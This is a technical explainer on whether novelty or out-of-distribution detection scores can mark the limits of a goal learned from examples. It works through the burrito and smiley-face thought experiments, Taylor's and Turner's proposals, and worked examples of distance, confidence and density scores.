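# Input-novelty scores and the boundary of a learned goal concept

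## Background: learned goals, their limits, and detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A machine learning system can learn a goal from examples instead of a written definition. People show it outcomes they want and outcomes they do not want, and training produces a rule, the system's goal concept, that separates the two groups. The rule has to apply to outcomes outside the examples, because a system that accepted only outcomes it had already seen could never produce anything new. But the examples do not determine how to classify some new outcomes, and a system that classifies them wrongly may bring about something nobody wanted.

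A novelty detector is a program that scores how much a new input differs from the training data. The input can be an image, a text, a sensor reading or a design file, but much of the research concerns image classifiers, which need a way to detect pictures of things outside the categories they learned. One proposal for keeping a learned goal within its limits is to run a novelty detector alongside the system and treat a high score as a sign that an outcome lies outside the goal.

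### How examples leave a goal open

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested giving machines a goal learned from examples. Simple machines would learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a powerful machine with this goal would cover the galaxy in tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions more accurately than any human, and that molecular pictures would certainly not fool it.

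Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that Hibbard had conflated telling any two images apart with deciding whether the difference takes one of them out of the category "smile". The first is easy, since a program need only compare their pixels. For the second, suppose the training set contains three smiles labeled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car labeled negative. The machine later encounters a fourth smile, a galaxy, a nanofactory and two molecular smiley faces. Two rules can fit every training label and still disagree about whether the molecular faces are smiles.

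The number of such rules is enormous. A 256 × 256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept gives each image a yes or a no, so there are 2^N possible concepts. Each labelled image fixes one of those answers, so 2^(N − n) concepts still fit a set of n labelled images. Any training set that anyone could collect is so small relative to N that it barely changes the exponent.

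This count shows that the examples alone cannot determine which rule a learner chooses. Every learning method also favours some rules over others (its inductive bias), and a bias close enough to human habits of classification could lead the learner to the intended rule. A bias towards simple rules may well work against the designers here, because the shape of a smile is easier to describe than the expression of a living person who is pleased. The simpler rule admits molecular smiley faces. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on a website about making AI systems pursue what people intend, adds that a machine would then produce them because a given amount of matter yields far more molecular smiley faces than complete human ones.

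Adding examples helps less than one might expect. A comment on *Communicating concepts in value learning* predicts that a system with superhuman engineering ability would fail even after seeing millions of acceptable and unacceptable objects, because examples cannot cover most of a very large space of possible actions. Some cases also depend on considerations that played no part in the labelling. Yudkowsky's example is a patient on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece cannot settle whether switching off the machine is murder, since nobody then was on life support and nobody labelling the pictures had to think about it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects the same problem on a larger scale with superintelligent AI, which would probably have options that no human could have imagined and that human concepts fit awkwardly at best. In such cases, the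 person who set the goal may not have a ready verdict either.

### Conservative concepts and the burrito problem

One response is to learn a conservative concept, a simple rule that fits the positive examples and admits as few other cases as possible. In Arbital's example, someone has a category in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these answers, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which are unlike the examples in other respects. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" admits only nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is a little more complicated and admits seven. The list "3, 5, 13 and 19" admits only four, but it just copies the examples and is no longer a simple rule.

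Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrate the same two errors with a physical product in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They imagine a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples of screwdrivers and 10,000 of other things. Under the simplest rule, it might make extremely tiny screwdrivers because they are cheaper to make. Under the narrowest rule, it could make none, because it cannot reproduce any of the originals to the precision of the scans. The desired rule lies somewhere between these, but Taylor and colleagues admit that they do not know whether "conservative concept" names a natural kind of rule. The number example supports their doubt, because the odd numbers and the primes are both reasonable answers and the definition gives no rate for trading simplicity against narrowness.

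In the smiling-faces example, a conservative concept might include only smiles on actual human heads experiencing pleasure. Arbital claims only that this comes closer to the intended goal than molecular smiley faces do.

The standard test case is the burrito problem, in which a system must make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and it must be safe for a human to eat. The system has seen five burritos and five other things. A rule can separate these two groups without excluding poison, because none of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. If the trainers added one laced with botulinum toxin, the system might still accept ricin, and if they added ricin, it might still accept radioactive iodine-131. Someone would have to think of every danger in advance. A conservative concept would instead rely mostly on the positive examples, which all happen to be free of poison.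 The sixth burrito would have to resemble the first five closely enough to be harmless too, without being a molecular copy of any of them.

A commenter on the Arbital page suggested that ordinary machine learning can already do this, with a training penalty of roughly

100(1 − λ)·FP + (1 − λ)·FN + λ·C.

Here FP is the rate at which the rule wrongly admits negative cases, FN is the rate at which it wrongly rejects positive ones, C measures the rule's complexity, and λ sets how much simplicity counts. The formula weights FP a hundred times as heavily as FN. But training can measure FP only on the negative examples at hand, so if none of them contains ricin, a rule that admits ricin gets no penalty for it. Another comment on the page makes the general point that the training data may be ambiguous in ways its makers do not know about, so the system has to stay very close to the positive examples.

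A novelty detector is meant to measure, roughly, whether an input is "very close to the examples", and people noticed the connection early. Taylor and colleagues thought that good anomaly detection, which means finding data points that do not fit a normal pattern, would usefully extend several methods of learning conservative concepts. The post *conservative classifiers* proposed a classifier that rejects any case sufficiently different from its training data.

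### How a novelty detector works

A detector gives each input a novelty score, which should rise as the input becomes less like the training data. Its operator sets a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. Machine learning researchers usually call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, because the aim is to find inputs from a different distribution than the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that, without a detector, will label a selfie as some kind of food.

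Yang and colleagues sort the scores into four families. Classification-based scores use a trained classifier's output, for instance its low confidence in its top prediction. Density-based scores rise as an input becomes less probable under a model of the training distribution. Distance-based scores measure how far an input lies from the training inputs, usually in a network's internal representation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes reconstruction-based scores as the error a network makes in rebuilding a new input after it has learned to rebuild the training inputs.

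At any threshold, a detector can flag a familiar input (a false alarm) or pass an unfamiliar one (a miss). Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses. Operators commonly have only familiar data when they set the threshold, so they choose one that most of those data pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses one standard measure, which sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and 5% are false alarms, then counts the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass.

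AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores above a random familiar one. Suppose four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four unfamiliar ones score 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.35 catches all four unfamiliar images but also flags one familiar image. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes that false alarm but misses two unfamiliar images. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

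A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a distance-based score to pick out dogs. The score reached 0.537, barely better than chance. A value below 0.5 means the score more often ranks the familiar input as more novel than the unfamiliar one. In *Decodable but Not Accessible* (2026), eight scoring methods applied to a model of skin lesions all reached only about 0.39 to 0.45.

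An AUROC also depends on which inputs the evaluator decides a detector should flag. A typical benchmark uses a network trained on one collection of photographs and counts every image from certain other collections as one to flag. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the best possible score for this task as the probability of the input under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. This ratio includes neither the correct label for the input nor the consequences of getting it wrong. A detector could therefore reach an AUROC of 1 on such a benchmark even if no one had checked whether the flagged images would satisfy a goal.

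### Unfamiliar inputs and outcomes outside the goal

The proposal to check a learned goal with a novelty detector therefore raises the question of whether the outcomes flagged as unfamiliar are the same ones that fall outside the goal concept. "Outside" must mean that the intended goal does not cover the outcome. If it meant only that the system's own rule rejects the outcome, molecular smiley faces would count as inside whenever the system had wrongly learned a rule that accepts them, and the detector would have nothing to correct.

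The detector's boundary matches the goal's boundary only if the detector flags every outcome outside the goal and no outcome inside it. These conditions are separate, because a detector that flags everything has no misses and one that flags nothing has no false alarms.

The detector may fail to meet the demand for no misses when a poisoned burrito looks like the examples, because it scores only the input it receives. It may also fail to meet the demand for no false alarms, as a case from *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* shows. A distant gamma-ray burst has raised the level of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, throughout the food chain, and every example burrito is made from ingredients with the raised level. A burrito with the ordinary level would then be the unfamiliar one. The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a comment that such a system would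 rule out all normal burritos. The case is contrived, as he said, but any feature that the examples happen to share can make a perfectly good outcome look strange.

How much each error matters depends on what the system does after flagging something. It might refuse, as a food classifier rejects a selfie. It might ask a person. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving car that warns the driver and hands over control when it encounters something that wasn't in its training data. In an example on Arbital, a system's best plan is to synthesise a burrito with a nanomachine, and it checks that step with the user before taking it. A system might also look for another plan, closer to what people have approved before, such as buying the ingredients at a shop and cooking them.

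The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. If it refuses to act, it loses the whole task. If it asks a person, the false alarm takes only a moment of their time, provided they can judge the answer and are not asked too often. If it switches plans, it loses whatever advantage the unfamiliar plan had. A miss has the same effect in all three cases, because an unflagged plan goes ahead without anyone checking it.

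## The argument that unfamiliarity marks the limits of a goal

In a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized the proposal in general terms. Arguments that AI is dangerous typically involve a system doing something unexpected and bad in a situation nobody has seen before. One way to reduce the risk is to detect such situations and have the system respond with something people know to be safe. This requires some reason to expect that bad outcomes will look new and good ones familiar. Jessica Taylor and Alex Turner each worked out a version detailed enough to show what that reason might be.

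### Taylor's natural burritos

Taylor, one of the researchers behind the screwdriver example, argues in *Learning a concept using only positive examples* that training data seem to define a domain in which people can judge confidently, and that edge cases lie outside it. A classifier trained on positive and negative examples still has to label every edge case positive or negative. Taylor drops the negative examples and tries to identify regions that contain no edge cases.

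Taylor's running example is a system that makes burritos with a nanofactory, an imagined machine that builds objects atom by atom. The training data are design files, each giving the exact arrangement of atoms in one burrito. From these the system learns a probability distribution b over possible burritos. She assumes it has unlimited computing power to do so. A burrito printed from a file drawn at random from b should differ little from an ordinary one.

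The danger comes when the factory can print only some designs, or when its operators want only the best ones. The distribution b gives every design at least a tiny probability. If the only printable burritos happened to contain hostile nanomachines, a system that restricted b to printable designs would be certain to make one of those. Taylor therefore measures how far the restriction departs from b, in "bits of unnaturalness":

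u = −log₂ P_b(B ∈ F)

Here B is a burrito drawn at random from b and F is the set of printable designs. If one natural burrito in eight is printable, u is 3. If one in a million is printable, u is about 20. For any other printing distribution f, Taylor defines u as the largest value of log₂(f(x)/b(x)) over all designs x. No design is then more than 2^u times as likely to come out of the printer as it would be under b, so

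E_f[c(B)] ≤ 2^u · E_b[c(B)]

for every cost function c that is never negative.

This guarantee is useful because c can stand for poisoning or some harm nobody has thought of, and the bound holds without anyone writing c down. But how reassuring it is depends on how safe natural burritos are. The expected harm is at most eight times that of a natural burrito at 3 bits, and at most about a million times at 20 bits.

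The bound also doesn't cover false alarms. Taylor points out that every new method of making burritos will produce ones that were improbable under the old methods, most of them harmless, so the system could end up making only burritos that look almost exactly like natural ones. To avoid this, she writes, people would need some way of deciding which deviations from the natural distribution are safe, but the detector was supposed to answer very nearly that question.

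Taylor raises two further problems. A distribution that is only slightly unnatural for one burrito may be very unnatural for a long series, because enough burritos would reveal most of f, and f could contain a dangerous message. When a commenter suggested choosing burritos with low information content relative to good recipes, Taylor replied that most of a burrito's information is in the random thermal arrangement of its atoms, so the burritos that scored best would be small, cold and crystalline.

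Taylor's set-up makes one part of the problem much easier than usual, because her detector reads a file that lists every atom, including those of any poison in the burrito. The file describes nearly the whole outcome, leaving out only the surroundings, such as who eats the burrito and what else the factory does. Taylor and colleagues make a similar assumption in their screwdriver example, where in the simplest case the system has detailed 3D scans, and they warn that incomplete observations would bring further difficulties.

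In *conservative classifiers*, Taylor applied the same kind of bound to a system that makes judgments, for example moral ones. The system predicts which questions it will meet and compares their probability with their probability in the training data. It uses its own classifier on question x with probability

π(x) = min{1, d · p_train(x) / p_test(x)}

and otherwise asks a human. The number d caps the expected cost of relying on the classifier, on a scale where the average cost for training questions is at most 1. Suppose d is 2, and one question makes up 1% of the training data but 20% of what the system expects to meet. It would use the classifier on only 2 × 0.01/0.20, or a tenth, of those occasions. Taylor noticed an awkward consequence. If the data carry timestamps, every new question has a later timestamp than anything in training, and the system rejects nearly all of them. The time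 of asking usually has no bearing on the right answer, yet it separates new questions from old ones perfectly.

### Turner's classifier with an "unknown" label

Turner's *Open-Category Classification* builds the caution into the classifier. He starts from Yudkowsky's burrito problem. An ordinary cat classifier divides all possible images into two regions, and both are far too large. Turner adds a third option, "unknown", and penalises the classifier for the share of input space it assigns to known classes:

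V = (number of inputs not labelled unknown) / (number of all inputs)

Take a classifier whose only input is one grey pixel with a value from 0 to 255. If it labels values up to 127 "dog" and higher values "unknown", V is 128/256, or 0.5. Training then minimises a total of roughly this form:

L + λ₁·V̂ + λ₂·R

L is the penalty for wrong labels, V̂ is a rescaled version of V, R measures the complexity of the rule, and the two λs weight V̂ and R. According to a comment on the post, the volume penalty must be added to L, not multiplied by it, because a classifier could bring the product to zero by labelling everything unknown.

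The volume term pulls the boundary in towards the examples, and the complexity term stops it from wrapping tightly around each one. The classifier may leave a few odd cats outside, but if more cats like them arrive, the growing penalty for mislabelling them forces the boundary outwards, which seems sensible.

No program can compute V by going through every possible image, since there are 256^196,608 colour images of 256 × 256 pixels. Turner suggests measuring volume in a neural network's compressed representation of the images instead. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in that representation, and the method fails if the network places unknown images among the known ones. He reports no experiments and recommends starting with input spaces small enough to enumerate.

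V gives every possible input equal weight, so excluding a million oddly coloured burritos from a learned goal lowers V exactly as much as excluding a million poisonous ones. Where the labels leave a case open, the penalties on volume and complexity determine whether the goal includes it, and neither penalty measures harm.

Paul Christiano (2016), another AI safety researcher, felt "hopeless" about relying on a system to extend the concept "burrito" to new data in the intended way. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever would be accepted, given enough time, by some burrito-identifying process that people can actually run. A learner rewarded for passing this test would have an incentive to stick to clear cases. Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from sample burritos looked much simpler than defining an ideal test, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect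 with enough computing power. They disagreed about how powerful the judge applying the test would have to be. Christiano thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the burrito maker. If it checked 1% of the burritos, it could use fifty times the maker's resources on each check. If such a judge can't be built, the learner has to infer the limits of the goal from the examples, which strengthens the case for a novelty detector.

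### Five premises

To conclude that a high novelty score means "outside the goal" and a low one means "inside", one needs something like the following premises.

1. Any outcome outside the goal differs in some property from every correctly labelled positive example.
2. The examples span the goal's harmless variation, so that acceptable outcomes differ from one another only in ways the examples already show.
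3. The difference in premise 1 shows in the detector's input.
4. The novelty score rises with that difference more than it rises with harmless differences.
5. All of this holds for outcomes that a planner selects, as well as for outcomes that turn up by chance.

Premise 1 is almost trivial. Whether a goal covers an outcome depends on the outcome's properties, so an outcome that the goal excludes must differ in some property from every correctly labelled positive example. These properties must include the circumstances, since a burrito with peanuts may be fine for one person and deadly for another. But every acceptable new burrito also differs from every example, if only in the position of its molecules. Difference alone therefore cannot distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, and the argument depends almost entirely on the other four premises.

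The requirement that the detector miss no bad outcomes depends on premises 1, 3 and 4. A bad outcome must differ from the examples, the difference must appear in the detector's input, and the score must respond to it strongly enough. If the difference doesn't appear in the input, a better scoring method cannot help, because the detector receives the same data for the bad outcome as for a good one.

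The demand for no false alarms depends on premises 2 and 4, which can partly substitute for each other. If the examples included every harmless wrapper colour, the colour of a new burrito's wrapper should not raise its novelty score. The examples would not need to include every colour if the score ignored colour.

Premise 4 is harder to satisfy than it may look, because the bad property can be a new combination of familiar features. Suppose the examples include peanut burritos for people without allergies and peanut-free burritos for people with them. A detector that scored each feature separately would not flag a peanut burrito for an allergic person as unusual.

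Premise 5 matters for both demands. A planner can compare a great many outcomes and pick one for its payoff, which may be very unlike the outcomes used to test the detector.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector receives two measurements of each burrito, its mass and the hue of its wrapper. The training burritos have an average mass of 300 g with a standard deviation of 20 g, and an average hue of 50 with a standard deviation of 2. The novelty score is the distance from the average, counted in standard deviations:

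score = √( ((mass − 300)/20)² + ((hue − 50)/2)² )

The operator flags anything that scores above 3. If the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, this flags about 1.1% of ordinary burritos.

Suppose someone makes a harmless burrito with a yellower corn wrapper, with a hue of 60 and normal mass. It scores 10/2, or 5, and the detector flags it. A poisoned burrito that weighs 300 g and has a hue of 50 scores 0 and passes. Moving the threshold cannot correct this, because 0 is the lowest possible score, so any threshold that flagged the poisoned burrito would flag all the others too.

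Adding training examples of burritos with many wrapper colours would remove the false alarm. If the standard deviation of hue rose to 10, the yellow burrito would score only 1, but the poisoned one would still score 0. The false alarm occurred because premise 2 failed, which the extra data would fix. The poisoned burrito passed because premise 3 failed, and the detector needs another measurement to catch it.

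Suppose the operator adds a toxin sensor that read zero for every training burrito. The score divides by the standard deviation of the training readings, which is zero for this sensor, so someone has to choose a minimum scale. Here it is 0.1, the smallest reading the sensor can distinguish from zero. The table shows the results with the original spread of hues.

| Burrito | Mass (g) | Hue | Toxin reading | Score without sensor | Score with sensor |
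|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 310 | 51 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Yellow wrapper, harmless | 300 | 60 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Poisoned | 300 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| New spice, harmless | 300 | 50 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |

The sensor flags the poisoned burrito, but it also raises a false alarm because it reacts slightly to a harmless spice that no training burrito contained. The operator could remove the false alarm by raising the minimum scale to 1, but then the poisoned burrito would score 2 and pass. The operator can't choose the right scale from the training data, because every reading in them was zero. Choosing it requires knowing what dose is dangerous, which is information about the goal that the examples lacked.

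*The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes the same problem with carbon-14. If a reading never varied in training, the data don't show whether it matters to the goal.

A sensor for one poison may also miss another, and adding more sensors would weaken the score. With twenty independent readings that all vary as mass and hue do, about 98% of ordinary burritos would score above 3. The operator would have to raise the threshold to about 6.1 to bring that share back to 1.1%. A burrito that was 4 standard deviations off in one reading and ordinary in the rest would then pass more often than not, though the detector with two readings would have flagged it.

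### When the proposal works

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) study a learner that sees only familiar inputs and must later separate them from unfamiliar ones. They prove that the learner can fail even when the two groups don't overlap. For example, the perfect rule might accept every number from 0 to 1 except one, but a finite sample of familiar numbers doesn't show which number to leave out. If a share α of later inputs is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) in all such cases. For α = 0.1 that is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error from accepting everything.

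The result changes if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The learner can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will reject few familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if the familiar inputs also lie within a range of known size, the learner can calculate beforehand how many examples are enough.

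Applying this to a goal requires treating "familiar" as "acceptable" and "unfamiliar" as "unacceptable". The gap must separate good outcomes from bad ones in the detector's own measurements. If the detector measures only mass and hue, there is no gap, because a poisoned burrito can match a good one exactly on both. Adding the toxin sensor can create a gap as wide as the smallest harmful dose on the chosen scale. The examples must also come from the same distribution as the acceptable outcomes the system will later meet, which is a version of premise 2. The number of examples needed can also become enormous as measurements are added. If acceptable outcomes fill a range ten gaps wide in every measurement, five well-placed examples cover the range for one measurement, but twenty measurements require more than 10^21.

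Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, need no gap, but they do need some data that contain the unfamiliar cases. One of their training sets is clean and the other is an unlabelled mixture in which a known share α comes from new categories. Let F₀(t) be the share of clean cases that score at or below t, and F_m(t) the same share for the mixture. The share of new-category cases at or below t is then

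F_a(t) = (F_m(t) − (1 − α)·F₀(t)) / α

Suppose α is 0.2, and 95% of the clean set and 77% of the mixture score at or below some threshold. Then F_a is (0.77 − 0.76)/0.2, or 0.05, so the threshold catches 95% of the new-category cases without anyone having to label them. With enough data, the detection rate holds however poor the novelty score is, but a poor score leads to more false alarms.

The amount of data this takes depends heavily on α. To ensure with 95% confidence that the detection rate falls at most five percentage points short, Liu and colleagues' formula requires about 315,000 cases in each set when α is 0.1 and about 35 million when α is 0.01. The formula is quite loose, and much smaller sets often did well in their experiments. On six standard datasets, the false-alarm rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. Overestimating α by one percentage point or less raised the false-alarm rate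 by as much as 33.6 percentage points.

The motivating case is a survey in which a program identifies insects in freshwater samples, and the proposal plausibly works there. The program's task is to count certain species, so an insect of another species is outside the goal. The specimen is in front of the camera, and the insects are not trying to evade the detector. Scientists may have a fair idea of how many insects belong to other species, and they can check each alarm. The proposal might also work in a factory that makes one fixed part and measures every dimension and material that matters, provided its examples cover the normal variation between batches.

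Liu and colleagues say their guarantee does not suit adversarial settings, because it assumes new-category cases come from one fixed distribution. Even without an adversary, if a single missed case would be a serious threat, they see little to do except collect more data or accept more false alarms.

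## What the different novelty scores measure

A novelty score's usefulness for checking a goal depends largely on premise 4, which requires the score to rise more with differences that matter to the goal than with harmless ones. The three most common kinds of score measure different things. An input can score high on any of them and still satisfy the goal, or score low on all three and violate it.

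| Score | Formula | A high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance | min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) | The input's features are far from those of every training class |
| Classifier confidence | 1 − max_c p(c given x) | The classifier is unsure which known class applies |
| Density | −log p(x) | Inputs like this one are rare under the training distribution |

### Feature distance

A neural network that classifies images first turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features, and then uses them to choose a class. In the table, h(x) is the list of features for input x, and μ_c is the average list for class c. The matrix Σ describes how the features normally vary, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where they vary a lot. The formula gives the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The mass-and-hue score for burritos was the square root of this formula,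 with one class and two features.

Whether the distance score detects a new kind of object depends on which features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these three categories with 95% accuracy, but the distance score was barely better than chance at detecting dogs because the network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. Training had not required the network to distinguish the two. Premise 3 holds in this case, since the photographs plainly show dogs, but the difference is mostly lost in the features from which the score is computed.

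To estimate how much error comes from such losses, Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They computed features for ImageNet photographs and for three sets of outside images, then trained a linear classifier to tell the ImageNet features from the outside ones. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled outside images, which a real detector would not have. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of 0.9 on fresh images, they count the 0.1 shortfall from a perfect score as irreducible error, due to "indistinguishable features". This is an estimate, not a proven limit, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate some of the remaining images.

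Much of the error occurs even though the features contain the difference. The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in hundreds of directions, most of which may have nothing to do with what sets the outside images apart. Li and colleagues kept only the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions of variation, using the outside images to choose the best number. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformer networks, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle had shown to be avoidable.

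But a selection of directions that improved detection on one set of outside images made it worse on the others. A designer who has only the training data therefore can't tell which directions to keep. Choosing a scale for the toxin sensor raised the same difficulty.

### Classifier confidence

A classifier gives each known class a probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The confidence score is 1 minus the highest probability, so if the highest is 0.97, the score is 0.03. If a photograph shows both a car and a truck and the classifier splits its probability evenly between them, the score is 0.5. The classifier reserves no probability for "none of these", so an object of an unknown kind can still get a probability close to 1 for some known class.

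Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores can be low for unfamiliar inputs and high for familiar ones. A network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes got high uncertainty scores, although they come from the training distribution. The scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

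They also tested 14 networks on three sets of outside images, with the usual threshold, which 95% of familiar images pass. The share of outside images that also passed (FPR@95) averaged 66.5% for the score in the table and over 60% for three related scores.

In a test on text, about 95% of the outside examples passed as familiar. The model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the outside examples called for the same judgment about sentences from image captions. If the model answers them correctly, there is no reason to reject them. The benchmark counts them as misses because they come from another source, so the miss rate is weak evidence of whether the model would fail at its task.

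For a learned goal, the two classes might be "meets the goal" and "does not meet the goal". Low confidence then marks outcomes near the boundary of the system's learned rule, which could be useful where that rule is roughly right. But a system whose rule wrongly classifies molecular smiley faces as meeting the goal may do so with high confidence.

### Density

Density comes closest to the everyday meaning of "unusual". Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define the set of anomalies as

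A = { x : p(x) ≤ τ }

where p is the probability density of normal data and τ is a threshold. They illustrate it with a distribution of cats. A dog has low probability under this distribution, but so does a LaPerm, which is a rare breed of cat, and so would a new breed. Ruff and colleagues call all three anomalies, since essentially the same methods detect them. Only the dog falls outside the concept "cat".

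Even an accurate density model may fail to detect most outside cases, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the training data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector uses this exact density. Its score is then x²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks inputs by |x|, their distance from 0.

Now let the outside cases follow N(2,1), as in an example from Li and colleagues. If X is a random familiar value and Y a random outside one, the AUROC is the probability that |Y| exceeds |X|. This happens exactly when Y − X and Y + X have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, and each is normal with mean 2 and variance 2. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1),

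AUROC = Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² ≈ 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855

Ranking by x without the absolute value gives Φ(√2), or about 0.921. No score can do better, because the outside density divided by the training density is e^(2x − 2), which rises with x. The perfect density model does worse because it scores −2 and 2 as equally novel, although outside cases hardly ever fall near −2.

Li and colleagues point out that, oddly, a detector can improve as its model of the training data gets worse. Suppose the detector uses the density of N(μ,1) and we can choose μ. The best model of the training data has μ = 0, but detection improves as μ goes to minus infinity, even though the model's fit to the training data becomes arbitrarily bad.

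The result is much worse if the outside cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. They cluster where the training data are densest, and the AUROC of the perfect density model falls to

1 − (2/π)·arctan 2 ≈ 0.295

Reversing the ranking would raise this to 0.705, the best possible here. But the reversed score would reach only 0.145 against the outside cases from N(2,1). The training data are the same in both examples, so you can't tell from them which ranking to use.

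*GradPCA* (2025) includes a general theorem of this kind. For any detector and any training distribution, there is some outside distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. That distribution can consist of outside cases that the detector flags no more often than familiar ones. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the outside cases, such as the gap that Garov and Chaudhuri required. The theorem doesn't show that these hard-to-detect cases are common in practice.

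AUROCs far below 0.5 also occur with real images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) includes a baseline that uses the likelihood from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.091 when the familiar images were small photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection and the outside images were photographs of house numbers.

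A better model of the training data doesn't reliably improve novelty detection. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to ImageNet features, then made it progressively worse by simplifying its covariance matrix. Its detection of images from outside the training data improved at every step. Reconstruction error can also miss novel inputs. An image generator trained on ImageNet often rebuilt noisy pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

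### How density depends on the coordinates

A density also depends on how someone describes the data. Suppose a cook cuts tofu into cubes with sides between 0 and 1 cm, and the side length x has density 2x, so larger cubes are more common. One person records the side length, another records the area of one face, x², and a third records the volume, x³. All three descriptions contain the same information, since anyone can convert one into another.

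The densities differ, however, because a density is probability per unit of whatever someone measures. If z = f(x) is the new measurement and f always rises or always falls, then

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

For volume, f′(x) is 3x², so the density becomes 2x/(3x²), or 2/(3x).

| Side of cube | Density by side | Density by face area | Density by volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 0.2 | 1 | 6.7 |
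| 0.9 cm | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

A density score treats the small cube of tofu as unusual when cubes are measured by side, but the large cube as unusual when they are measured by volume. When they are measured by face area, every cube has the same density, so the score cannot rank them. These results differ because of the choice of measurement, not because of estimation error or any change in the tofu.

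Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this freedom is almost unlimited. Take a positive density p and any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. There is then an invertible change of coordinates under which the density of every point equals s. In one dimension the new coordinate is

z(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

The change of coordinate has derivative p/s, so the density in the new coordinate is p divided by p/s, which is s. With more dimensions, changing one coordinate is enough. Relabelling the axes could therefore, in principle, give poisoned burritos an ordinary density score.

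The problem remains even when the data are made to follow a standard distribution. Le Lan and Dinh also show that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. We therefore can't infer which inputs are near the centre of a normal distribution just from knowing that the features follow one.

These transformations are artificial, but ordinary data formats also involve choices made without anomaly detection in mind. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, nearly all the pixels of an image are close to black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as the odd ones. But in the usual colour coordinates, the white pixels occupy a region a thousand times smaller than that of the black pixels, so the two have equal density and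 a density score flags only the dark grey pixels.

Probabilities of whole categories avoid this problem, but someone has to choose the categories. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model of individual breeds gives a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. A model with only two categories, dog and cat, gives them equal probability and would be better for detecting other animals. The right level of detail depends on what the user wants to count as outside.

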